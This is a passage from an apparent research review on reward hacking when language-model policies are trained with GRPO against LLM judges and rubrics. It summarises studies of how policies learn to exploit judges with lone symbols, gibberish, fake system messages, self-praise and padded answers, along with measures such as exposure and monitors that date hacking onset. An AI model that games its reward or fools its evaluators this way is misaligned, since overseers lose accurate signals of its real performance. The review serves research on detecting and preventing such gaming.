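Their study starts from a puzzle in an earlier experiment. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with known answers. Rules first compared each of the policy's answers with the known one. Because rules often reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4, a small language-model judge then rechecked the rejected answers.

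The researchers compared an off-the-shelf judge with a version they had fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of good verdicts. Among answers the rules had rejected, the original judge recognized 49% of the correct ones and the fine-tuned judge recognized 62%. When the fine-tuned judge accepted one of these answers, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the original.

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original judge but did worse in training. After about 450 iterations its rewards surged, while the gold score from GPT-4o did not rise with them and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. The original judge's rewards stayed close to the gold score throughout. Its policy peaked at an average of 57.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for the fine-tuned judge's policy and 55.0 for a policy trained on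 the rules alone.

Yet the original judge had many flaws. When Huang and colleagues gave it worthless answers directly, it accepted 23.6% of those made of symbols and 20.8% of the gibberish. The fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of the symbols and 10.6% of the gibberish. The policy used gibberish against the fine-tuned judge, even though that judge accepted it about half as often as the original did. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws.

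### Exposure

A static test of this kind measures only the judge's false-positive rate (FPR), meaning how often it accepts a given kind of bad answer as good. But GRPO can reinforce only what the policy actually produces, so the policy's propensity to give that answer matters just as much. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two to get the flaw's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{propensity} \times \text{FPR}$$

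Multiplying again by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of bad answers rewarded in the first step. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. It makes an empty claim of expertise in 4% of them, and the judge accepts 30% of those, so the claim earns 256 × 0.04 × 0.30 ≈ 3.1 rewards per step. It gives a fake proof in 1% of answers, and the judge accepts 90% of those, which earns 2.3 rewards per step. By this measure, the policy should exploit the empty claim first, even though the judge is three times as likely to accept a fake proof.

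If a behaviour takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards, the behaviour that earns rewards fastest at the start should take hold first. The exposures below are all in rewards per step of 256 answers.

### Making rare answers common enough to study

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 of its ordinary answers for 14 known patterns for fooling a judge, including lone symbols, gibberish, fake system messages and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. Only 19 answers matched any of them. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the exposure would be below 0.03.

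They therefore raised the policy's propensity for each pattern before training. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with the 14 patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each dose. The judge stays the same when the dose changes, so this design separates the effect of propensity from that of FPR.

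Before each run, they measured the false positive rate (FPR) by giving the judge each pattern as the answer to 471 problems. They measured propensity from 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of the number sampled in a training run. During training, the judge supplied the only reward, while a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, tracked whether answers were correct.

| Runs | Number | Purpose |
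|---|---|---|
| Four core judges, hard and easy problems | 24 | Main test |
| Three other judges, hard problems | 9 | Whether the result carries over to new judges |
| Fine-tuned policy with no added patterns | 3 | Control |
| One pattern blocked by rule | 4 | Whether the next flaw is predictable |
| Only two patterns added | 6 | Exposure against FPR or propensity alone |

The first three rows cover the 36 main runs. For the other ten runs, Lyu and colleagues also recorded in advance which pattern the policy would exploit first and roughly when. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

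### Twelve correct predictions out of twelve

The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest FPR in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five, it ranked highest on neither factor alone.

Another comparison measures how often each predictor ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. In the 24 core runs, exposure did so 97.4% of the time, FPR alone 93.7% and propensity alone 84.7%. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did so only 37.9% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. FPR alone is therefore a good guide to which flaws are dangerous, and exposure's clearest advantage is in predicting which of several dangerous flaws the policy will exploit first.

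The count of 12 overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the 12 runs began from only three fine-tuned policies. The runs with two added patterns are a cleaner test. Each began from its own policy, and Lyu and colleagues chose the patterns so that exposure would disagree with one of its two factors. Exposure was right in all six. The table shows the first run for each pair:

| Judge | Added pattern | Propensity | FPR | Exposure | Exploited first |
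|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| | Unsupported explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| | Reasoning opener with no reasoning | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupported explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | |

Exposure also predicted the timing fairly well. With x as the exposure, the winners of the main runs took hold at about step t, where

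$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03\log x$$

Doubling the exposure therefore roughly halves the time until exploitation begins. The formula predicts a start at step 89 for the empty claim of expertise and step 119 for the fake proof, with a margin of error of almost a factor of two in either direction. In the six runs with two added patterns, exploitation began at 62–73% of the predicted step, which is within that margin.

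These experiments resolve much of the puzzle about Huang and colleagues' two judges, though the gibberish is harder to explain. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three policies against both judges. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge every time but the original only once, in the one run where a pattern's exposure was high enough. The fine-tuned judge accepted one symbol on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on only 13%. Huang and colleagues had averaged over many symbols, which made the two judges look similar. Since both judges faced the same policies, the difference comes from their FPR on the exact text that the policy produces, not from propensity.

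### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the untrained policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. In the main runs, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, seven had exploitation only on the hard problems, and none had it only on the easy ones.

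The likely reason is that GRPO grades on a curve. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a problem, giving a reward of 1 to those and 0 to the rest. The average reward is q, so an accepted answer beats it by 1 − q. The squared deviations of the eight rewards add up to 8q(1 − q), and dividing by seven, as in the usual formula for a sample, gives the variance. The advantage of an accepted answer is then

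$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem, where often none of the other answers were correct.

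Rejected exploits matter too, because they get a negative advantage. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability F, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{F-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. With F = 61%, a pattern averages about +1.0 on hard problems, where q is about 20%, but slightly below zero on easy ones, where q is about 64%. Exposure doesn't account for this, so it overestimates the danger of common patterns on easy problems.

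The same correction reverses the forecast for the empty claim and the fake proof. At q = 20%, the claim's FPR of 30% leaves a margin of 10 points, which gives 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004. The fake proof's margin is 70 points, which gives 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007, so the policy should exploit the fake proof first. Exposure predicts the right pattern in this example only if the judge accepts less than 10% of the policy's answers overall. Lyu and colleagues also multiplied propensity by average advantage, and the resulting score, like exposure, ranked all 12 winners first. Its figure for separating exploited from unexploited patterns was 99.3%, compared with 97.4% for exposure. The score looks like the better tool, though it was a secondary analysis. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so they may differ in more than difficulty.

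### Blocking one flaw, and later takeovers

A developer who knows about a flaw may block it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the core runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of these, they blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, which was not the one the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited the same flaw as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and it switched to another flaw with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

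Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs. FPR alone predicted none, but Lyu and colleagues had picked runs where the two measures would disagree, which biases the comparison toward exposure. In the fourth run, the pattern that exposure predicted had an FPR of 30%, close to the 26% of all answers that the judge accepted, and it never became common. The formula for average advantage would suggest that result, but the score based on average advantage also predicted the wrong pattern.

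These results suggest that patching only a judge's worst flaw before training may not be enough. When several flaws have similar exposure, patching one mostly changes which one the policy exploits. It would be better to recalculate the exposure of every remaining flaw and train only if all are low. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, though that threshold applies only to 300-step runs with this set-up.

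Exposure does not predict which pattern a run will end with. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and in all six the judge accepted the second more often. Two of the table's pairs were especially prone to this. In three of the four runs where the high-propensity pattern won at first, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300, in one case starting only 10 steps later.

Average advantage explains these takeovers. Once the lone symbol fills most of each group, q approaches the symbol's own acceptance rate, say 69%. The symbol then has an average advantage near zero, while a rarer pattern that the judge accepts 86% of the time still has a positive one. Exposure determines which flaw the policy exploits first, but FPR has more influence over which it exploits last, provided the policy is still producing the alternative at that point. In one run the policy had stopped producing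 it and kept exploiting the first flaw.

### What a successful prompt measures

Lyu and colleagues did not use prompt search, so what follows is analysis.

When a prompt instructs the policy to produce a behaviour, the policy does so almost every time, even if it would rarely do so otherwise. Propensity is then close to 1, so exposure nearly equals the judge's false positive rate (FPR). A prompt that games a judge therefore mostly shows what the judge accepts, and it shows very little about how often the policy would try the behaviour unprompted.

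The main runs give a rough idea of how much this reduces accuracy. A perfect prompt search over the 14 patterns would presumably pick the one with the highest FPR. That pattern was the first exploited in 6 of 12 runs, so the same-flaw claim would have been right half the time. This is far better than guessing among 14 patterns, and the takeovers suggest that the claim might be right more often in longer runs. But the experimenters chose the propensities, and a different set of doses would have given a different figure.

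A developer can measure a policy's propensity to produce an exploit before training with little compute. After a search finds the exploit, the developer can remove the optimized prompt, sample a few thousand answers from the policy that will go into training, and count how many contain the exploit. If none of 4,000 do, the exploit's exposure is at most 0.19, a tenth of the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs. The count requires a way to detect the exploit automatically, which is easier for a lone symbol than for a misleadingly authoritative tone. If the optimized prompt will also be used during training, the policy's propensity under that prompt is the relevant one, and the search result is a much more direct warning.

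These results give little support to the claim that a judge is safe to train against if it has low exposure to known patterns. Lyu and colleagues also tested a newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. They did not train against it because these exposures were so low. It is reasonable to predict from them that a policy would not exploit those 14 patterns, but it could still find one that was not on the list.

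### Small policies and artificial propensities

The evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The patterns are crude and easy to detect, and an essay judge's bias toward a certain style would be very different. Most importantly, the policy did not exploit any judge in the three control runs. The timing formula predicts that at the policy's natural exposure of less than 0.03, exploitation would start no earlier than about step 11,000. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows why no exploitation appeared in runs of 300 steps.

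Larger runs can reach rare behaviours without help. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 answers in each batch. If each iteration was one batch, their policy had written about 3.7 million answers by iteration 450, some 48 times as many as in one of Lyu and colleagues' full runs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, describes other cases. In one, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same empty reasoning opener. In another, a policy collapsed in 5 of 10 repeated runs on one set of mathematics problems, mostly into empty answers. Those ten runs differed only in their random seed, so a forecast of whether a policy will find a rare flaw may have to be a probability.

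Accidental seeding also happens in practice. *Countdown-Code* used OpenAI's o4-mini to write about 16,000 example solutions to arithmetic puzzles and kept those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of the remaining solutions were cheats. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. When the models were fine-tuned on these examples first, several of the others learned to cheat too, two of them at peak rates of 80–90%. The doses in Lyu and colleagues' two-pattern runs were higher, at 3–3.8% in total, but of the same order of magnitude.

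Seeding may also determine the kind of exploit a model uses. In *Countdown-Code*, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model cheated almost entirely by disabling the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had found its own exploit changed the puzzle's target number. The models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to measure propensity on the exact model that will enter reinforcement learning, after any fine-tuning.

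### Two forecasts from coding tasks

Sampling a few thousand answers cannot measure the rate of an exploit that appears once in a million. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate such rates in coding tasks where the grader is a program with a known loophole. Its researchers wrote the first few words of a model's reasoning to steer it towards the exploit, then let the model continue. They gave each resulting exploit less weight the less likely the model was to write that opening itself. The best openings came from a copy of the model fine-tuned to exploit the graders.

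The method underestimated the exploit rate by two to five orders of magnitude at early checkpoints and became roughly accurate only when exploits were already common. At the first checkpoint, it estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, while the true rate was about 3 in 10,000. The slope of the estimates over the first three checkpoints was more useful, as it perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit later became common from the ten in which it did not. EleutherAI considers this test too easy because it mostly distinguished a model trained on exploits from models trained on ordinary data. The experiments also used fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning throughout.

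The underestimates occurred because the model could write code that fooled the grader without intending to. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned exploiting anything. An instruction to cheat would not reproduce how these exploits arise. Openings written by another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked less well than those from the fine-tuned copy. They led to exploits 0.5% of the time at five words, against 4.1%, and their trend predicted later exploitation about as well as chance. Prompt search also relies on text that another model may have written, so it probably misses similar exploits.

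In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) use a simulator to predict when a policy will exploit a known loophole in more than half of its answers. Their policies wrote code that had to pass unit tests, and in the main environment a policy could get full marks by writing its own test. For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the policy will solve it, exploit the loophole or do neither. At each step, it draws simulated answers from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for that problem and for others according to patterns learned from real runs.

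Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes. The median error in the predicted time was 11.3%. Predicting from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because such runs vary so much. The correlation between the simulator's ranking of the recipes and their actual order was 0.85.

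Deng and colleagues found that a policy that exploits more at the start does not necessarily reach 50% sooner. This is compatible with the exposure results, because exposure ranks flaws within one run, where they share the same learning rate and problems. Those settings can differ between runs, and the differences can outweigh the starting rate. For example, exploitation came earlier when the policy was given easy problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when exploits face little competition from correct answers, which would fit Lyu and colleagues' findings about difficulty.

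The simulator is limited as an early warning because it needs several real runs in which the policy has already exploited the loophole. A developer can use it to predict when a known exploit will appear, but not which flaw the policy will find in an untested judge. Exposure is more promising for predicting the flaw.

### Random and consistent errors

An imperfect judge does not necessarily ruin training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a policy on basic programming problems and randomly reversed the rewards for whole groups of answers. When they reversed 20% of groups, the average final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without errors. At 30%, it stayed within about two points. The uncertainty is larger than those differences, and at 20% the true loss could be almost three points.

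Random reversals do little harm because they cancel out. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

With p = 20%, the policy still gets 60% of the original signal, in the right direction. It cannot learn to cause the errors, because they don't depend on what it writes. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem appeared, and they note that such errors don't represent a judge's persistent blind spots. When they replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's rewards rose while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. They did only one training run with each judge and did not identify what the policy had exploited.

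In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors by training models on decimal arithmetic with a perfect checker and adding errors to it. Random errors slowed training but barely changed the final result. Consistent false positives, in which the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, were much more harmful, and the damage depended on the word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, final accuracy was 85.6% without added errors, 64.3% when the word was a polite opener, and 0.6% when it was the name of a programming language.

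When the model learned to add the polite opener, it kept reasoning mostly correctly and stopped improving once every answer earned a reward. The programming language led the model to write code it could not run and make up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the average true advantage of answers that contain the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. A rare trigger could still spread if it tended to appear in correct answers, because the policy learned it along with them. Exposure counts only rewards for bad answers, so it would miss this way of spreading. It also does not measure how much harm a flaw will do, which is what the severity claim is about.

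A checker with a lower overall error rate can still produce a worse model. One of Egashira and colleagues' checkers accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. When they narrowed it to accept errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced a worse model, probably because it taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) kept a checker's error rate fixed and changed only how consistent its errors were. They used it to train a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, and it accepted one wrong answer to each. At first, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had a different wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average. These runs varied widely, and half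 of the ten ended below 13%, but at a higher learning rate the wrong answer spread in all ten.

The difference arises because all the problems share the same weights. If the checker rejects an answer on 63 problems and accepts it on one, training on the 63 lowers the answer's probability on all 64. That doesn't happen when the checker accepts the answer on every problem. The effect disappeared when each problem had separate parameters. Li and colleagues also found that two repairs to the checker could remove the same number of errors yet lead to accuracies up to 38 points apart. They recommend fixing the mistakes that the model repeats across problems.

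This makes a successful prompt search stronger evidence than the argument about propensity alone would suggest. The same prompt is used for every question, so if it raises the judge's score across a whole test set, it exploits an error that the judge makes consistently. Random mistakes would average out over the questions, and a quirk that affects a single question would barely change the total. Prompt search therefore tends to find errors that training can amplify, though the policy must still produce the behaviour without being told to.

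## Training against rubric judges with known biases and incomplete rubrics

Wang and colleagues built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) to test when a policy learns to exploit a judge's consistent errors without being told to. CHERRL adds one known bias to a rubric judge, so the researchers know which flaw the policy can exploit and how much of its score comes from that flaw.

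### One planted bias per run

The reward in CHERRL has two parts. One judge scores the answer against its rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge looks for a planted feature and, if it is there, adds a bonus:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

Wang and colleagues planted four biases. The lexical bias rewards certain words, such as "empower" or "feel free", and the tone bias rewards warm closing phrases. The self-praise bias rewards statements that the answer meets the user's needs, and the format bias rewards a fixed three-part layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight runs across two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction-following tasks) and HealthBench (medical conversations with criteria written by physicians).

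The clean score comes from an ordinary language-model judge, so it is free of the planted bias but may still have other biases. When two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to when two signals rise together. The first is the average gap between the biased and clean scores, which is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so the gap is 0.10 if a fifth of answers earn it. The second is the share of top-scoring answers in which fixed text patterns detect the planted feature. They smooth both signals over five steps and combine three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 pairs, they find the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds, and they take the most common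 of these steps as the onset.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table gives its onset, with an odds ratio in brackets that Wang and colleagues use to explain the timing:

| Planted bias | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Step 116 (1.09) | Step 91 (0.91) |
| Tone | No hacking | Step 68 (1.02) |
| Self-praise | Step 478 (0.53) | Step 460 (0.57) |
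| Format | Step 301 (0.86) | No hacking |

Some of these dates are less certain than others. The 12 candidate steps for the format bias range from 301 to 443, while those for the lexical bias on HealthBench all fall between 91 and 95.

### How often the feature accompanies good answers

Wang and colleagues' first of two factors is discoverability, or how soon the policy finds a bias. They argue that it depends on whether the feature already tends to appear in good answers, which they measure with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The ratio divides the odds that the feature appears in a successful answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) by the odds that it appears in an unsuccessful one.

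Suppose a policy writes 200 successful answers, 20 of which contain self-praise, and 300 unsuccessful ones, 50 of which do. The odds of self-praise are 20 to 180 (0.11) among the successful answers and 50 to 250 (0.20) among the unsuccessful ones. The odds ratio is about 0.56, so self-praise is more common in unsuccessful answers. As the policy improves at the task, self-praise becomes rarer, which should delay its discovery.

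Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio went with a later onset, but the pattern is weaker across datasets. When Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with other bonus sizes, the relationship failed at bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, according to their own figures, although they report that it held throughout. With a bonus of 0.3, the lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 versus 0.88) but a much earlier onset (step 133 versus step 316).

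The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common the feature is. If self-praise had appeared a tenth as often in the example, in 2 successful and 5 unsuccessful answers, the ratio would still be about 0.6. The bonus is also large enough to outweigh the association with poor answers. In the example, 29% of answers with self-praise succeed, compared with 42% of those without it. If success were worth 1 point and failure 0, answers with self-praise would average 0.13 points less for success but receive a bonus of 0.5. GRPO should therefore reinforce self-praise from the start, and the delay probably has more to do with how rarely the policy produces it. That would fit the exposure results, since this judge rewards the feature almost every time.

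The odds ratio may be a better guide to damage. Training with the clean judge alone raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached 44.4 with the lexical bias and 43.2 with the tone bias, but fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. On a separate instruction-following test, the policies trained on VerInstruct scored 27.3 with either the lexical or the format bias and 23.7 with self-praise, down from 31.7 before training. On both datasets, self-praise appeared last but did the most harm, so an early onset doesn't imply severe gaming. Self-praise was also the exploit most strongly associated with poor answers. Egashira and colleagues' trigger words showed a similar pattern, with common triggers leading to collapse when they were associated with worse answers.

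### What the model can do when told to

The second factor is exploitability, or how fast the exploit spreads once the policy has found it. In most runs it spread very quickly. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the lexical feature rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The format bias on VerInstruct was the exception, taking 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. Changing the size of the bonus had almost no effect on that speed.

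Wang and colleagues suspected that the format exploit spread slowly because Qwen3-4B had trouble producing the layout. They asked the untrained model for each feature directly, in 300 trials per bias, and used the biased judges to check the results. The model succeeded in 100% of trials for the lexical feature, 98.67% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. The lower rate for format is consistent with their explanation, but the evidence is limited to one slow run and one low success rate.

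The same figures can test what prompt-level evidence shows about training, though Wang and colleagues did not use them this way. A prompt search against the biased judge would easily have exploited the tone bias, because a single instruction to close warmly would earn the bonus in nearly every answer. This would raise the average score by about 0.49 points if the clean score did not change. In training, the policy never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct, but on HealthBench it exploited that bias sooner than any other.

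Prompted ability cannot explain that difference, because the model is the same in both runs. It also predicts the wrong order on VerInstruct, where the policy exploited the format bias 177 steps before the self-praise bias, despite being much worse at producing the format than the self-praise when prompted. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of hacking in two runs to the rarity of warm closings in instruction-following tasks and of rigid layouts in medical answers, which left training little to reinforce. They expect much longer training would have led to hacking in those runs too.

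If a prompt search had found all eight planted biases, the same-flaw claim would have held for six of them. This probably makes the claim look more reliable than it is, because each run had only one planted flaw, as in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, and the bonus was worth half of the clean scale.

Developers may therefore have to watch the training run itself. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the answers and visible scores from different steps and looks for a growing pattern, without access to the clean score. Its better version dated the start of hacking in six runs to within 20 steps on average, for about 5 cents a run. Simpler monitors that read the policy's reasoning at 16 fixed steps missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

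### When the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet

An incomplete rubric can also let a policy score well without producing good answers, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated this problem from judge error in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

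To measure judge error, they had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same answers against the same rubrics as the training judge. Any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's score must come from the judges. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria the training judge had just started to credit, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

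| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Verdicts that were wrong credits | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

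The weak judge's 10.3% is more serious than a comparison with the 39% suggests, because the two figures have different denominators. The untrained policy met only about 29% of the medical criteria. If the judge missed 6.8 points of that and wrongly added 10.3, it credited about 33% of criteria, and nearly a third of those credits were wrong before training began. Training raises the score by increasing the number of credits, so the share of credits that are wrong matters more than the judge's overall accuracy.

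Scores on HealthBench, an outside test, confirmed that the weak judge's errors harmed training. The policy trained on medical questions with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and barely fell afterwards. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under the weak judge, about 25 percentage points, so using a more capable policy did not help.

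Mahmoud and colleagues then used a language model to sort all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole in 36.0% of cases, credited something the answer only implied in 34.6%, and accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in 29.4%. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions hardly changed with the judge, the subject or the stage of training. This is encouraging for tests that use little compute, because the kinds of error visible at the first checkpoint were the kinds the policy exploited later. However, the categories are broad, so two quite different exploits could fall into the same one.

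A developer can look for this sort of error by editing answers. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. Some required content may have survived the editing, but probably not enough to explain such high rates. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general statements instead, the judges still gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B against each of these judges, its reward from that judge rose while its score from a stricter panel fell.

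### When the rubric leaves something out

Better judging did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model's answers. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without a rubric.

In ratings made without a rubric, the policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their overall quality fell by 1.02 points, and they almost tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

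The rubrics encouraged this because 90.2% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the answer to be free of errors or unwanted content. Listing every way a medical answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

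The judges' instructions may exaggerate the reversal. Judges without a rubric were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, and that instruction comes close to describing the trained policy's faults. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The overall rating also fell more after training with the weak judge than with the strong one, by 2.26 points versus about 1 in medicine and by 1.65 versus 0.31 in science.

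*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal but traces much of it to how the reward adds up the criteria. Under a weighted sum, a policy that misses the one vital recommendation can make up the points by meeting easy, less important criteria. In medicine, training raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while a score based on separate physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, the physician-based score ended at 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Limiting answer length brought almost no recovery (27.1). A rubric can therefore be a bad training target even if it mentions everything that matters.

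### Which failure a prompt search could reveal

None of these researchers ran a prompt search against their judges, so this part is analysis. A search would probably exploit both the judge's errors and the rubric's flaws. An instruction such as "mention every related condition and add a disclaimer" could earn credit for criteria the response doesn't meet if the judge is careless, and for criteria it does meet if the judge is careful but the rubric is lopsided. The choice of gold score determines what the developer learns from the search.

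If the gold score comes from a stronger judge with the same rubric, the search can reveal judge error but not an incomplete rubric. The stronger judge would confirm that the new answers meet more criteria, and the developer would conclude that the prompt was better. Revealing an incomplete rubric requires a gold score that doesn't depend on the rubric, such as expert ratings of the whole answer. Exploiting an incomplete rubric is overoptimization but not, strictly speaking, judge gaming.

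In a side experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues put each question's rubric into the untrained model's prompt, and the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. Training with the weak judge never raised the panel's score above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science. The comparison favors prompting, because an ordinary prompt search must find one instruction for all questions and would not have each question's rubric. Still, the experiment shows that the untrained model could already meet most of the criteria when it knew them. Mahmoud and colleagues graded these answers only against the rubric, so the answers may have had the same faults as the trained policy's.

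They also used such answers to decide when to stop training. With x as the question, C as its rubric and o as an answer the policy writes with the rubric in view, they average the difference in log-probability per token:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or above. Under the weak judge, Δ levelled off or reversed in mid-training while the judge's score kept rising. But under the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the end of the medical run, even though that run produced the policy that lost to the original model in 78.4% of comparisons. Δ can reveal judge error but not an incomplete rubric, and the same is true of a stronger judge with the same rubric.

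Small edits to answers can reveal a rubric's bad incentives before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* altered the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore raise its reward by dropping the key advice and adding a medical term, which is roughly what the trained policy did. This test needs no separate gold score, because whoever writes the edits knows which version is worse. However, the researchers modelled these edits on the behaviour of trained policies, so someone testing a new rubric would have to guess which edits to try.

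### Dropping criteria at random

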